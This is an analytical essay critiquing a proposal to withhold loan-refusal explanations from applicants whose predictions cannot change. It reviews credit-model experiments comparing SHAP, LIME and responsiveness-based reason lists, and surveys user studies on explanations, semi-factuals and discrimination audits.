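Cheon and colleagues point out that scores of zero for every feature can mean either that the person has a fixed prediction or that she has joint recourse. The scores can't distinguish these cases because each score tests one feature at a time.

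Three people apply to the lender that approves at 100 points. As before, each can gain up to 15 points by clearing her card balances and up to 12 from a raise.

| Points short | Score for card balances | Score for income | Situation | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 17% | Single-feature recourse | List both features |
| 26 | 0% | 0% | Joint recourse | Warn that features must change together |
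| 40 | 0% | 0% | Fixed prediction | Withhold the explanation and notify developers or regulators |

To tell the last two applicants apart, the lender has to test combinations of changes. It can do the arithmetic for a simple points system, but it may have to sample again for a boosted model with continuous features, and successful combinations can be very rare. The applicant who is 26 points short needs almost the largest possible gain on both features. If every combination is equally likely, only about 0.3% of them would get her the loan, and there is a 28% chance that a sample of 461 would include none of these. The lender would then wrongly tell regulators that her prediction was fixed.

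It is also unclear what she would receive if the lender classified her correctly. Cheon and colleagues write that the lender can "include a warning against assuming feature independence", which suggests a list of features with a warning attached. But in their experiments, they give no list to people with joint recourse, and they present this as a way to avoid harm. A warning alone wouldn't tell her which features to change.

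The rule gives a list only to people with single-feature recourse, so it leaves out people who must change several features at once. A lender could extend it by scoring pairs of features. With 20 features, there are 190 pairs, and scoring groups of three would add another 1,140 combinations. The applicant who is 26 points short could then learn that she needs both to pay off her credit cards and to get a raise. She would also need to know how much to change each feature, since almost all smaller changes to the two would fail.

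An alert about a fixed prediction is meant for people who can do something about the model. Developers might be able to choose an equally accurate model that leaves fewer people without recourse, as was possible with the heloc data. Cheon and colleagues don't say what a regulator should do with an alert, or how many alerts would justify intervening. They also call for "an alternative notification framework" for people with fixed predictions but don't describe one, so it's unclear what the lender would tell those people.

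### The argument for stronger protection

Cheon and colleagues state their claim of stronger protection in a single sentence and don't set out the reasoning in full. For people with fixed predictions, it can be reconstructed like this:

1. A letter that lists reasons leads the applicant to believe that changing a listed feature could get her the loan. (Empirical.)
2. Some applicants have fixed predictions. (Empirical, and different for each model.)
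3. If an applicant has a fixed prediction, changing the listed features won't get her the loan. (True by definition.)
4. Applicants who believe otherwise lose time, money and hope on changes that fail. (Empirical.)
5. An applicant who gets no list avoids these losses. (Empirical.)
6. Any other benefits of the list are too small to outweigh the losses. (Partly empirical and partly a value judgment.)
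7. Therefore, withholding the list protects applicants with fixed predictions better than sending it.

Cheon and colleagues have data on how many people have fixed predictions and how often lists name features that can't help, but they did not study anyone who received a letter. They write that a list can give a person "the impression" that she could change the features on it. This is plausible, but some readers may take the letter only as what it officially is, a statement of why the lender refused them.

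Withholding reasons may not prevent wasted effort either. Paying down cards and earning more are familiar advice, so someone who receives no reasons may try them anyway. She might try more things than she would have with a list, because she doesn't know what counted. The lender could also correct the false impression by sending the reasons and explaining that no change to them would have altered the decision. The argument for silence holds only if silence works better than a list with this explanation, not just better than a list alone.

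Cheon and colleagues reply that many of the other goals of explanations have their own solutions, such as audits for discrimination and methods for training less discriminatory models. They don't suggest anything to replace the letter in helping people find errors in their files.

The argument is weaker for people with joint recourse. No single change would help them, but a list could name exactly the features they need to change together. The danger is that they will change only one, and a clear instruction to change both would prevent this without withholding anything.

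Cheon and colleagues also say the scores give stronger protection because they can detect misleading lists. That benefit doesn't require withholding explanations either. A lender could compute the scores, alert its developers to every fixed prediction, and still tell each applicant why it refused her.

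## What did the lending experiments find?

The argument for withholding lists depends partly on how many refused applicants have fixed predictions and how often the usual lists name only features that can't help. Cheon and colleagues measured both on public credit data. They trained nine models, one for each combination of three datasets and three model types, and compared five ways of choosing the features for a refusal letter.

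### Datasets, models and lists

The datasets are heloc, German credit and givemecredit, which Kothari and colleagues also used in their audit. FICO, the credit-scoring company, released heloc for a 2018 competition on explainable machine learning, and German credit dates from 1994. The models are logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as a points system does; random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees; and XGBoost.

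Cheon and colleagues used five methods to list up to four features for each person refused a loan. One method chose the features with the highest SHAP scores, and another chose those with the highest LIME scores. Two more used the same scores after removing immutable features. The fifth used responsiveness scores. The first four methods listed four features for every refused person, but the fifth gave no list to people without a responsive feature.

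The researchers then used the model and the actionability constraints to check which of the listed features were responsive. The experiments therefore did not test what people would do with the lists.

### Logistic regression on heloc

Suppose the logistic regression model for heloc refuses 1,000 people. At the rates in the paper, 410 of them could get approved by changing one feature, and 368 would need to change two or more together. The other 222 have fixed predictions.

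All 1,000 people would get a SHAP list, but 773 of the lists would contain no responsive features. LIME would do worse, with 927 lists containing none. Deleting immutable features would lower the SHAP count to 703. The new method would produce 410 lists, all containing only responsive features.

SHAP failed in 773 cases. In 590 of them, the person had no responsive feature, so no method could have named one. In the other 183, a responsive feature existed but SHAP left it out. Better scoring would fix those 183 lists, but the lender would still have to decide what to tell the other 590 people instead of naming a single feature.

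The lists for people with fixed predictions can look encouraging. In one example, SHAP listed the average age of the person's accounts and the share of their revolving credit in use. People can change both, but no change would have got this person approved.

### Results for the other models

The table shows results for logistic regression and XGBoost on all three datasets, as percentages of the people each model refused. The first row comes from the published paper, and the rows with an asterisk come from an earlier draft. Where the two versions overlap, their figures differ by up to 13 percentage points, so the rows with an asterisk are approximate.

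| Dataset and model | Single-feature recourse | Joint recourse only | Fixed prediction | SHAP list has a responsive feature | Same, immutable features deleted | LIME list has a responsive feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heloc, logistic regression | 41.0 | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.7 | 29.7 | 7.3 |
| heloc, XGBoost* | 29.8 | 21.2 | 49.1 | 19.3 | 24.9 | 7.4 |
| German credit, logistic regression* | 73.4 | 19.2 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 33.6 | 0.0 |
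| German credit, XGBoost* | 65.5 | 19.1 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 33.2 | 0.0 |
| givemecredit, logistic regression* | 72.4 | 12.0 | 15.6 | 54.5 | 68.2 | 44.2 |
| givemecredit, XGBoost* | 76.0 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 48.7 | 59.4 | 59.1 |

The published results for random forests are similarly spread out. SHAP highlighted a responsive feature for 21.8% of refused people on heloc, 10.9% on German credit and 73.2% on givemecredit.

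The heloc row for XGBoost needs particular caution because it reports 49.1% fixed predictions, while Kothari and colleagues found 22.3% for XGBoost on the same dataset. Two models of the same type can evidently leave very different shares of people without recourse.

The draft and published versions of the paper also show how much the results depend on choices other than the model. Both versions report identical accuracy for every model, which suggests that the models did not change. Yet for logistic regression on heloc, the share of fixed predictions rose from 19.1% in the draft to 22.2% in the published paper, most likely because the researchers revised the rules about what people can change, or the way the software applied them. For the random forest on givemecredit, single-feature recourse stayed at 93.2%, but the share of SHAP lists with a responsive feature rose from 60.4% to 73.2%,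 probably because the SHAP calculation changed.

### Comparing the methods on a common base

Cheon and colleagues report that 100% of their lists contain only responsive features. For SHAP, the figure is at or near zero with every model. The 100% figure follows from the definition of their method, which lists only features that pass the responsiveness test. The researchers grade the lists with the same test, model and rules, so the figure would be 100% on any dataset. It also leaves out the people who get no list.

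A fairer comparison counts everyone the model refused. On heloc with logistic regression, SHAP highlights a responsive feature for 22.7% of them, and the new method does so for 41.0%. Only people with single-feature recourse have a responsive feature to highlight, so SHAP highlights one for 22.7/41.0, or about 55%, of those people. The draft's figures for this model give the same 55%.

The next table repeats the calculation for all nine models. Each number is the percentage of people with single-feature recourse whose list names at least one responsive feature. The new method would score 100 in every row. Asterisks again mark figures from the draft.

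| Dataset and model | SHAP | SHAP, immutable features deleted | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| heloc, logistic regression | 55 | 72 | 18 |
| heloc, XGBoost* | 65 | 84 | 25 |
| heloc, random forest | 69 | 74 | 43 |
| German credit, logistic regression* | 0 | 46 | 0 |
| German credit, XGBoost* | 26 | 51 | 0 |
| German credit, random forest | 23 | 74 | 0 |
| givemecredit, logistic regression* | 75 | 94 | 61 |
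| givemecredit, XGBoost* | 64 | 78 | 78 |
| givemecredit, random forest | 79 | 85 | 47 |

SHAP reaches more than half of these people on heloc and givemecredit, and few or none on German credit. Deleting immutable features, which did not help the older applicant in the age-and-savings example, brings SHAP above 70% for seven of the nine models. This simple filter therefore provides much of what the new method adds for these people, although on German credit it can still miss about half of them.

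This comparison makes SHAP look better than it should because it counts a list as a success if it names one responsive feature, even if the other three are useless and the applicant can't tell which is which. With the random forest on heloc, 218 of every 1,000 SHAP lists contain a responsive feature and practically none contain four, so at most 654 of the 4,000 features listed can be responsive. At least 84% of the reasons SHAP gives for this model therefore provide no recourse.

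Suppose each refused applicant picks one feature at random from her list. With SHAP, between 5% and 16% would pick a responsive feature. With the new method, 32% would, which is everyone who has one. This is a substantial improvement, although some of them would still fail because they would change the feature by the wrong amount.

That improvement comes entirely from testing features on the model before naming them. Withholding lists from the other 68% contributes nothing to it.

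### Who gets no list

The rule as tested gives a list only to people who could get the loan by changing a single feature, so it leaves out many people who have recourse. On the heloc dataset with logistic regression, 368 of the 590 people without a list, or about 62%, could get the loan by changing several features together.

The proportion varies with the model. In the draft's results, it is about 30% for XGBoost on heloc and 72% for logistic regression on German credit. The extreme case is the random forest on givemecredit, where 6.8% of refused people get no list but only 0.2% have fixed predictions, so about 97% of those who get no list do have recourse.

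The way the experiment grades lists also makes giving applicants an explanation look worse than it is. If SHAP lists card balances and income for the applicant who is 26 points short, it has named exactly what she needs to change. The experiment would count that list as containing no responsive feature, because changing only one of the two would not get her approved.

Some of SHAP's 773 failures on heloc may be lists of this kind. Up to 368 of them went to people with joint recourse. The reachable sets could be used to test how many of these people would have been approved if they had changed all the listed features together. That test would show whether a warning to change several features together would have made the misleading lists useful.

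### Features cut into yes/no steps

The main experiments, for instance, replace monthly income in givemecredit with three yes/no features: at least 3,000, at least 5,000 and at least 10,000. The model then receives the same income values for someone who earns 5,100 a month as for someone who earns 9,900. If reaching 10,000 would get them both approved, they count as having the same recourse, though the first needs a raise of 4,900 and the second a raise of 100.

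Splitting a feature into several also affects which ones reach the top four. The heloc data originally had 23 features, and the version in the experiment has 43. Twelve of these are immutable, including five that are steps of a risk score from an outside source and five that record whether and how badly the person has ever been late with a payment. The risk score alone could fill all four places on a SHAP list.

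A lender that followed FinRegLab's framework would first add up the scores under each reason code, so the outside score would take one place and leave three for other reasons. Cheon and colleagues instead describe taking the highest-scoring individual features. Grouping might improve SHAP's results by making room for features an applicant can change. It could also make them worse, since several scores for a fact the applicant can't change might be too small to make the list separately but large enough when added together.

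The experiment may also understate how well lenders' own lists would do. For the plots in their appendix, Cheon and colleagues rank features by the absolute size of their scores, ignoring whether a feature counted for or against the applicant. A lender explaining a refusal would leave out the features that helped. If the main comparison also used absolute sizes, some places on the SHAP and LIME lists went to features already in the applicant's favour.

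Most of the people in the results were also in the model's training data. The researchers trained on 80% of each dataset but made lists for refused people in all of it. The draft's refusal rate of 22.9% on German credit shows this, because it equals 229 of the full 1,000 people but not a whole number of the 200 in the test sample. This overlap matters most for XGBoost on German credit. Its ranking accuracy (AUC) was 0.971 on the training data and 0.794 on new people, so its behaviour on the training data may be a poor guide to its behaviour on future applicants.

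The German results also rest on only about 200 refusals per model, so chance alone could move a figure such as 33% by about six points in either direction. The givemecredit sample is large, but XGBoost ranked new borrowers less accurately than logistic regression did, with an AUC of 0.793 against 0.844, so a lender would have had little reason to use XGBoost.

### Rules that decide the results

Some of the actionability constraints in these experiments are hard to defend. In givemecredit, one yes/no feature records whether a person's debt ratio, which compares monthly outgoings with income, is 1 or more. The rules let this feature change only from no to yes, so a person whose ratio is 1 or more can never bring it below 1. If a SHAP list names this feature for such a person, the experiment counts it as a reason without recourse. The case study that uses actual amounts lets the debt ratio move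 in either direction, so the one-way rule is probably a mistake.

The rules also leave out side effects that would help people. If someone's income doubles and nothing else changes, their debt ratio halves, but the constraints for givemecredit don't connect the two. On heloc, the outside risk score stays the same whatever the person does, although it would probably improve as they paid down their balances. Some of the 222 people with fixed predictions might have recourse if the score could rise with their other improvements.

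Other rules are more permissive. On the heloc dataset, they allow the time since a person's last missed payment to increase to more than five years, with the length of their account history rising to match, and count this as a change to a single feature. This is a form of recourse, but it doesn't help someone who needs a loan to repair a roof this winter.

The constraints for heloc contradict each other in the same way as those for givemecredit. One list allows the features for the number of instalment loans and revolving accounts only to increase, and another allows them only to decrease. The software can't have enforced both, because the draft describes a person who could get approved by changing their number of revolving accounts. But it matters which one it enforced, because that determines whether the person would need to open accounts or close them. A letter that lists only "number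 of revolving accounts" doesn't tell them which to do.

The researchers' software library, *reachml*, comes with the code for the experiments, so other people can rerun them with different rules. By default, the library limits each feature to the range between its lowest and highest values in the data. That probably explains why the case study allowed monthly incomes of about three million. The library's introductory example sets narrower limits and lets monthly income change by at most 5,000.

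The same example also shows how easily a rule can be miscoded. According to a comment, credit utilization can change by up to 1 in either direction, but the code sets the upper limit on the change to −1 and the lower limit to +1. No number is both at least 1 and at most −1, so the rule, read literally, makes utilization impossible to change. A lender that copied it could conclude that some applicants had no recourse even though paying down their cards would have been enough.

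### Is asking for a smaller loan recourse?

The constraints have their largest effect on the German credit dataset. Only nine of its 36 features can change, including those about bank accounts, a guarantor and time in the current job. Of the 27 that can't, 13 describe the loan, including four for its amount and four for its length. On this dataset, LIME never named a responsive feature with any of the three models, and SHAP never named one with logistic regression.

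A lender might well refuse someone because the loan is too large or too long. If SHAP highlighted the amount, the amount would count as a reason without recourse in the experiment. Yet an applicant whose letter gives the reason "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" might sensibly ask for a smaller loan.

The stricter rule, which Arunkumar also applies to eligibility decisions, is defensible. An offer of 6,000 doesn't help someone who needs 10,000 for an operation. If any smaller loan counted as recourse, almost everybody would have it, because most lenders would presumably approve a small enough amount.

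But many applicants ask for a round number, or for a little more than they need. Someone buying a used car may find it much easier to choose a cheaper one than to find a guarantor or stay another year in the same job. In other research on recourse, asking for a 10% smaller loan is a standard example of a practical change.

The case for counting a change to the loan as recourse is clearer for its length than for its amount. An applicant who borrows the same 10,000 over three years instead of two pays more interest, but she gets all the money she asked for and can do what she planned. It is hard to see why this should count as recourse any less than waiting years to lengthen her record at one address, which the rules allow.

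Whether an applicant can change the loan amount depends on what she needs the money for, which only she knows. The lender could run the check twice, first with the loan as requested and then with a smaller or longer one. An applicant who passes only the second check has no way to get the original loan, but she could still get credit. Under the rule as Cheon and colleagues tested it, she might get no list, even though the most useful thing the lender could tell her is the largest amount it would approve.

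### Other evidence on how common the problem is

Kothari and colleagues found the same share of fixed predictions for logistic regression on heloc, 22.2%. This confirms that the calculation is repeatable, but it isn't an independent check, because Berk Ustun co-wrote both papers and both use the same data and similar rules. The 2025 follow-up by Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, which Ustun also co-wrote, is mainly about how many samples a lender needs to estimate responsiveness rather than which lists help people more.

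Arunkumar's 2026 study comes from outside the group, but it was about language models explaining fixed rules, so it can't confirm the percentages for SHAP and LIME in lending.

The study by Blattner and colleagues is still the nearest outside comparison for lending, and it came closer to lenders' actual practice. Roughly 35% of rejected applicants in that study got reasons that had nothing in common with their path to approval, less than half of SHAP's failure rate on heloc. The gap is partly due to Cheon's stricter test. A path to approval can combine several changes, and a list that named only one of them would count as overlapping in Blattner's study but as a complete failure in Cheon's. In both studies, at least a large minority of applicants got reasons that don't lead to approval, but the heloc percentage is a poor estimate of how many real letters have this fault.

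## What do studies with people show about reasons they cannot use?

The case for giving no explanation to people who can't change their predictions assumes that a list of reasons would lead them to waste effort they would otherwise save. No published study appears to have tested this directly by giving a list to some people without recourse, giving no explanation to others, and comparing the results. Most of the closest experiments involve people who have recourse, or decisions unrelated to credit.

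### Planning from a list of reasons

Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, tested which kinds of explanation lead to better plans. Participants played a careers counsellor helping students whom an employer had turned down for an internship. Each student's CV rated four skills from zero to five stars. For each student, participants read the hiring manager's feedback and a timetable for the next three semesters, then chose up to four courses that would each add one star to a skill. The plan had to get the student accepted, preferably soon, because the student was short of money and might be evicted. Participants earned a small bonus for each successful plan, and the bonus was five times as large if the plan took two semesters instead of three.

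The feedback came in several formats. A counterfactual explanation showed one improved CV that would have succeeded. Reason codes listed three skills in order of importance. The second experiment compared reason codes with feature attributions, a bar chart that also showed how much each skill mattered. The third compared reason codes with a pair of counterfactuals. In some tasks, the timetable let people follow the feedback in two semesters. In others, following it took three, although another plan took only two. About 100 people took part in each experiment, and each person used both formats being compared.

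The times in the table are averages for successful plans only.

| Experiment | Format | Plans accepted | Semesters, timetable suits the feedback | Semesters, timetable doesn't suit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 1 | Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 2 | Feature attributions | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 2 | Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
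| 3 | Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

In the first experiment, students were accepted about equally often with reason codes and with a counterfactual, but reason codes led to much faster plans when the timetable was awkward. Every successful plan took two or three semesters, so the averages imply that with an awkward timetable, roughly half of the successful plans took two semesters with reason codes, compared with one in ten with a counterfactual. Most participants copied the counterfactual even when this made the student wait. With reason codes, more participants looked for useful courses that were available soon.

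The third experiment is less favourable to reason codes. Two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate by almost 16 percentage points, though the plans were again slow when the timetable didn't suit them. Upadhyay and colleagues give most weight to speed under such a timetable, which they consider the most realistic test. But that measure leaves out failed plans, and a student is worse off after two semesters on the wrong courses than after three on the right ones.

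Participants' preferences did not reliably predict which format worked. About three-quarters preferred the alternative to reason codes in every experiment, including the second, where that alternative, a bar chart, brought no improvement. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, found a similar mismatch among 288 people who judged other people's loan applications with a model's help. Those participants found counterfactual explanations harder to understand but made more accurate decisions with them.

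These reason codes were also better advice than many refusal letters give. Upadhyay and colleagues ranked the skills by how much one more star in each would add to the student's score, which is the skill's weight in the model. A student could improve any skill on the list, and any improvement helped. Participants had also practised on two tasks and seen whether their plans worked. Even so, more than a fifth of the plans in the first experiment failed. Someone with a list of SHAP features and no practice would presumably do worse, but the experiment can't show by how much.

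The study is somewhat encouraging about people with joint recourse, who have to change several features together but might change only one of those listed. Participants with reason codes typically put the most courses into one important skill and spread the rest over others. The task encouraged this by giving them four courses to use, so the result isn't strong evidence about what people would do with a letter. But it suggests that people can use a list of features if someone tells them the features have to change together.

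People may also reject advice that would work. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) gave 20 people 20 refused loan applications and two possible routes to approval for each. Advice in this field is commonly judged by how small a total change it requires, but participants chose the route with the smaller change only about 64% of the time. One said they would rather move from a private-sector job to a government one than ask for a smaller loan. Two others ranked five features they might change, and one put credit score near the top while the other put it near the bottom.

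In a second study with 41 people, Choudhury and colleagues predicted 84% of choices by taking into account how hard each person found each change and the most they were willing to do. The loans were imaginary and people did not actually make the changes, but their choices suggest that a feature can have a high responsiveness score for someone who would never consider changing it.

### Borrowers who saw their credit scores

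The best evidence that people act on information about their credit comes from a field experiment with 406,994 customers of Sallie Mae, a US student lender, reported in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019). In 2015 Sallie Mae began to show borrowers their FICO score, which many US lenders use to judge creditworthiness, on its website, along with two reason codes for the main factors behind it. The lender regularly emailed about 90% of the borrowers, chosen at random, to say that their score was available. The rest could see the same page but got no emails.

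After a year, the emails had raised the share of borrowers who had looked at the page by eight percentage points. In the group without emails, 17.5% had a payment at least 30 days late, and the share was 0.7 percentage points lower in the group that got them. This effect is small, but most people who got the emails never looked at the page. If the emails worked only by getting people to look, then looking reduced the share with a late payment by about nine percentage points among borrowers who looked because of the emails, and raised their scores by about eight points. After two years, the effect on late payments was no longer statistically significant, though scores were still slightly higher.

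For 30% of these borrowers, the codes had no direct implications for action. A typical code was "Length of time accounts have been established". The emails reduced late payments among these borrowers too. This is the closest that field evidence comes to testing reasons without recourse, and here such reasons did not prevent people from improving. The codes may still have done some harm, which the study can't rule out because Homonoff and colleagues had no group that saw the score without the codes. These borrowers also hadn't just been refused anything, and they could all benefit from paying on time, whatever the codes named, whereas a person with a fixed prediction has no equivalent step to take.

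A survey of 3,511 of the borrowers gives some idea of why the emails worked. Those who got them were 3.4 percentage points less likely to overestimate their own score. They were no better at identifying which habits improve a credit score, but over 90% of the comparison group already answered correctly about each habit except one. Respondents had somewhat higher scores than non-respondents, so the figure may be lower among refused applicants. But if most people already know the standard advice, withholding a list is unlikely to prevent much wasted effort.

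The benefit also varied with borrowers' scores. Late payments fell by 3.2 points among borrowers with scores between 600 and 638, and by an average of 0.4 points in the other groups. The lowest-scoring tenth did not improve as much as the 600 to 638 group. Homonoff and colleagues suggest that the information helps most when people have made some financial mistakes but don't have the most entrenched problems. People with no route to approval may therefore not gain as much from seeing their scores as the average borrower did.

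### How people take a refusal

There is little evidence about how people read adverse action notices. In a survey of 200 lenders by the credit-scoring company VantageScore, more than 75% worried that consumers didn't understand the notices, and only 10% said their customers understood reason codes well (CNNMoney, 2014). A third thought clearer language would help, according to Experian's *Lender survey shows concern over consumer understanding of credit scores* (2014).

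The survey covered lenders, not the people who get the letters, and VantageScore has a commercial interest in the subject. Even if the lenders were right, the results could support either side of the argument about silence. A person who doesn't understand a code may ignore it, and then it can't mislead her, or she may guess what it means and do the wrong thing.

Employers rarely explain why they reject job applicants. *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) reports that most applicants whom employers ignore feel frustrated or disappointed. Generic explanations also frustrate applicants. One applicant, tired of hearing that other candidates were a better fit, wanted the employer to "tell me why they are a better fit".

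According to the same paper, ignored applicants are less inclined to apply for other positions with that employer. If the employer's model would never accept someone, giving up could save her a good deal of effort. But she might have a real chance at a different job there, and she can't tell that from the employer's silence. Part of the frustration may come from hearing nothing at all, and a lender can avoid that by sending a clear refusal without reasons. It would be useful to know how people react to such a refusal, particularly if the lender explains that it left out the reasons because they wouldn't help.

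### Explanations with no content

Reasons that a person can't use might still make her feel that she has had an answer. Researchers have studied an extreme case, the placebic explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains no useful information. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said only that she had to make copies. People were less willing to accept an empty reason for a larger favour, and a loan refusal is much more serious than a short wait at a photocopier.

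In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea with a mock-up of a nutrition app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw placebic ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. Both groups with explanations also reported more trust than the group without them on all but one trust question.

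The study had ten people in each group, all with a background in IT, so the result is only suggestive. The placebic text also had some content, because it told people that following the recommendation would give the best result. All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to that promise rather than to the presence of an explanation.

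A larger experiment found less of a placebo effect. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to work out when imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the public pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answers. A third got no explanations. Another third got placebic explanations, such as that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The rest got explanations they could apply to other cases, such as that people with long lifespans should file later. All three groups then did ten new cases without help.

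| Explanations during practice | Average error in the test, in years |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.05 |
| Useful | 2.52 |

People who had seen useful explanations did significantly better than those shown placebic ones, yet the two groups were equally satisfied with the system that gave the explanations. A lender therefore can't conclude from a lack of complaints that its letters are helping anyone. But placebic explanations did not make people significantly more satisfied with the practice session than no explanations did, so this experiment doesn't support the idea that any explanation pleases people more than none.

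The comparison most relevant to the argument about withholding reasons is between placebic explanations and none. The two groups' errors differed so little that Shymanski and colleagues treated their results as equivalent. The useless explanations neither helped people nor did them noticeable harm. A reason without recourse might be worse, because it names something specific to change and can misdirect a person's efforts. Shymanski and colleagues did not test misleading explanations, but suggest doing so in future.

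Other studies have mixed results on whether poor explanations persuade people. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image-recognition experiment in which explanations that made little sense to people made them underestimate the system's accuracy. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, people guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer of them followed the model's prediction when it came with a bogus explanation than when it came with none. Shymanski and colleagues also describe two studies in which empty explanations made a decision seem more trustworthy or less biased, but only when people thought a human had made it. Applicants might therefore react differently to the same poor reason depending on whether they think a loan officer or a model refused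 them.

### "Even if" explanations

A lender could tell the older applicant in the age-and-savings example, "Even if you had savings of 60K, we would still have refused you, because you are over 60." A semi-factual explanation like this names something that could have been different without changing the decision. It lets the lender explain the refusal without giving a misleading list. Semi-factuals suit fixed predictions well, because any change the person could make can follow the words "even if", and a lender that has verified that the prediction is fixed has already run the necessary checks.

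Kenny and Huang (2023), in *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*, ran what they describe as the first user test in explainable AI to compare semi-factuals with counterfactuals. People found semi-factuals more useful when the lender had approved the loan, for example when they learned they could make a smaller down payment. Kenny and Huang question whether semi-factuals convey useful information when the loan is refused, and object that they then make the person's situation "seem helpless".

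If no change would help, that impression is accurate about this lender. The impression would be false for someone with joint recourse, who could hear that a higher income alone wouldn't have helped and conclude that nothing would. A lender would also have to avoid suggesting that other lenders would refuse the applicant too.

Older psychological research suggests that semi-factuals could have the effect that supporters of silence want. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) reports earlier experiments in which "even if" thinking could convince people that an outcome would have happened anyway, lessen their regret, and persuade them not to take further action. That would help people who would otherwise save pointlessly for two years, but harm those who would otherwise dispute an error or object to an age limit. None of this work tested people whom a lender had refused.

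Aryal and Keane's own studies are about which semi-factuals people prefer. In the first, 15 people judged 32 loan decisions, half of them refusals. For each decision, they chose between a bare semi-factual, such as "Even if you asked for a $10k loan, you would still be refused", and a longer version that added another feature as the reason, picking the one they thought would be more useful feedback for the customer. They chose the longer version 80% of the time for refusals and 69% for approvals. In the second study, another 15 people compared bare semi-factuals that the researchers' method rated as good or bad. They preferred the ones rated good for 81% of refusals and 69% of approvals.

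Both options were always semi-factuals, so participants couldn't say that neither was useful or that they would rather have a counterfactual or no explanation. The results show that a lender that uses "even if" statements should probably include the "because". They don't show that a refused applicant would understand such a statement correctly, feel better for reading it, or stop trying to make changes that can't work. The samples were also very small, and the participants were judging feedback for somebody else.

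The "because" part could recreate the original problem. Aryal and Keane's method chooses the feature to name there by gradually changing the "even if" feature and using SHAP to find which other feature's contribution grows most steadily. It doesn't test whether changing that feature would alter the decision. A person might read, "Even if you had asked for half as much, we would still have refused you, because of your credit score", and spend a year raising her score for nothing. A lender could prevent this by also checking the second feature on the model and, if no change to it would have helped, saying so.

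The course-planning task could test all this with fairly small changes. Researchers would include some students who would be rejected whatever courses they took, charge participants for each course they chose, and let them recommend applying elsewhere. Different groups would receive no reasons, a ranked list, the same list with a warning that no change would work, or an "even if" explanation. Comparing how much each group wasted on courses would show whether withholding reasons prevents useless effort, and whether an honest explanation prevents it just as well.

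## What is lost when people without recourse are told nothing?

People who are denied a loan can use the reasons for more than getting that loan. They can dispute a false reason, object to an unfair one, or take what they have learned to another lender. Even if an experiment showed that withholding a list saves people from useless effort, the comparison would be incomplete without these uses. Most objections to the recourse-only rule concern them.

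### Hiding what the refusal depended on

Barocas and colleagues warned that counterfactual explanations that favour easily changed features can hide the part that race played in a refusal. The warning applies equally to a list of responsive features. Barocas and colleagues also note that the US statute behind adverse action notices is an anti-discrimination law. An applicant may need to know that something outside her control decided her case before she can judge whether to contest it.

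People who get a list of changes to make can also be left unaware that something they can't change counted against them. Suppose a lender approves applicants at 100 points and takes 20 points off for being over 60. A 62-year-old has 90 points, and clearing her card balances would add up to 15, so the lender sends her a list that includes card balances. The advice is sound, but the letter doesn't mention her age, and at 59 she would have had 110 points and got the loan with the same balances. She will probably conclude that the lender refused her because she owed too much, when in effect she has to pay down her cards to make up for her age.

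Cheon and colleagues propose alerting developers or regulators, but only about fixed predictions. This applicant has recourse, so no one would be alerted about her.

People who would give explanations only to those with recourse answer worries about discrimination by saying that audits are a better way to find it. An auditor can run the model on thousands of files, whereas an applicant sees only the lender's decision on their own. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for questioning a model about its decisions, uses a test that an auditor could adopt, changing only a person's sensitive features, such as sex, and checking whether the decision changes too. If it does, the paper treats the result as prima facie evidence of discrimination that needs further investigation. Under European law, a presumption of discrimination shifts the burden of proof to the accused organisation, which has to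 show that it did not discriminate or that it had a justification.

In the age-and-savings example, this test would reveal the age limit immediately, because all 40 people over 60 who have the savings would get the loan if only their age changed. It would not flag the older applicant without savings, because the model would refuse her at any age. But an auditor who found the age limit through the 40 would know that it applies to her too.

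The test doesn't account for proxies, which are features that stand in for a protected characteristic. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) gives ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples, and notes that a combination of features can also act as a proxy. A refusal letter is unlikely to reveal them either, because an applicant who reads "occupation" can't tell whether the model is using it as a substitute for sex.

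Experiments with people mostly support the case for audits. In *Discrimination Exposed* (2025), Skirzynski, Danks and Ustun tested an assumption behind right-to-explanation laws, that explanations help people detect discrimination by an algorithm, and found that they did not help. According to Ustun (2025), the explanations failed even when participants had training, when the researchers controlled for participants' beliefs, and under otherwise ideal conditions. Berk Ustun also co-wrote the paper that proposes the recourse-only rule, so this is not an independent assessment of the rule.

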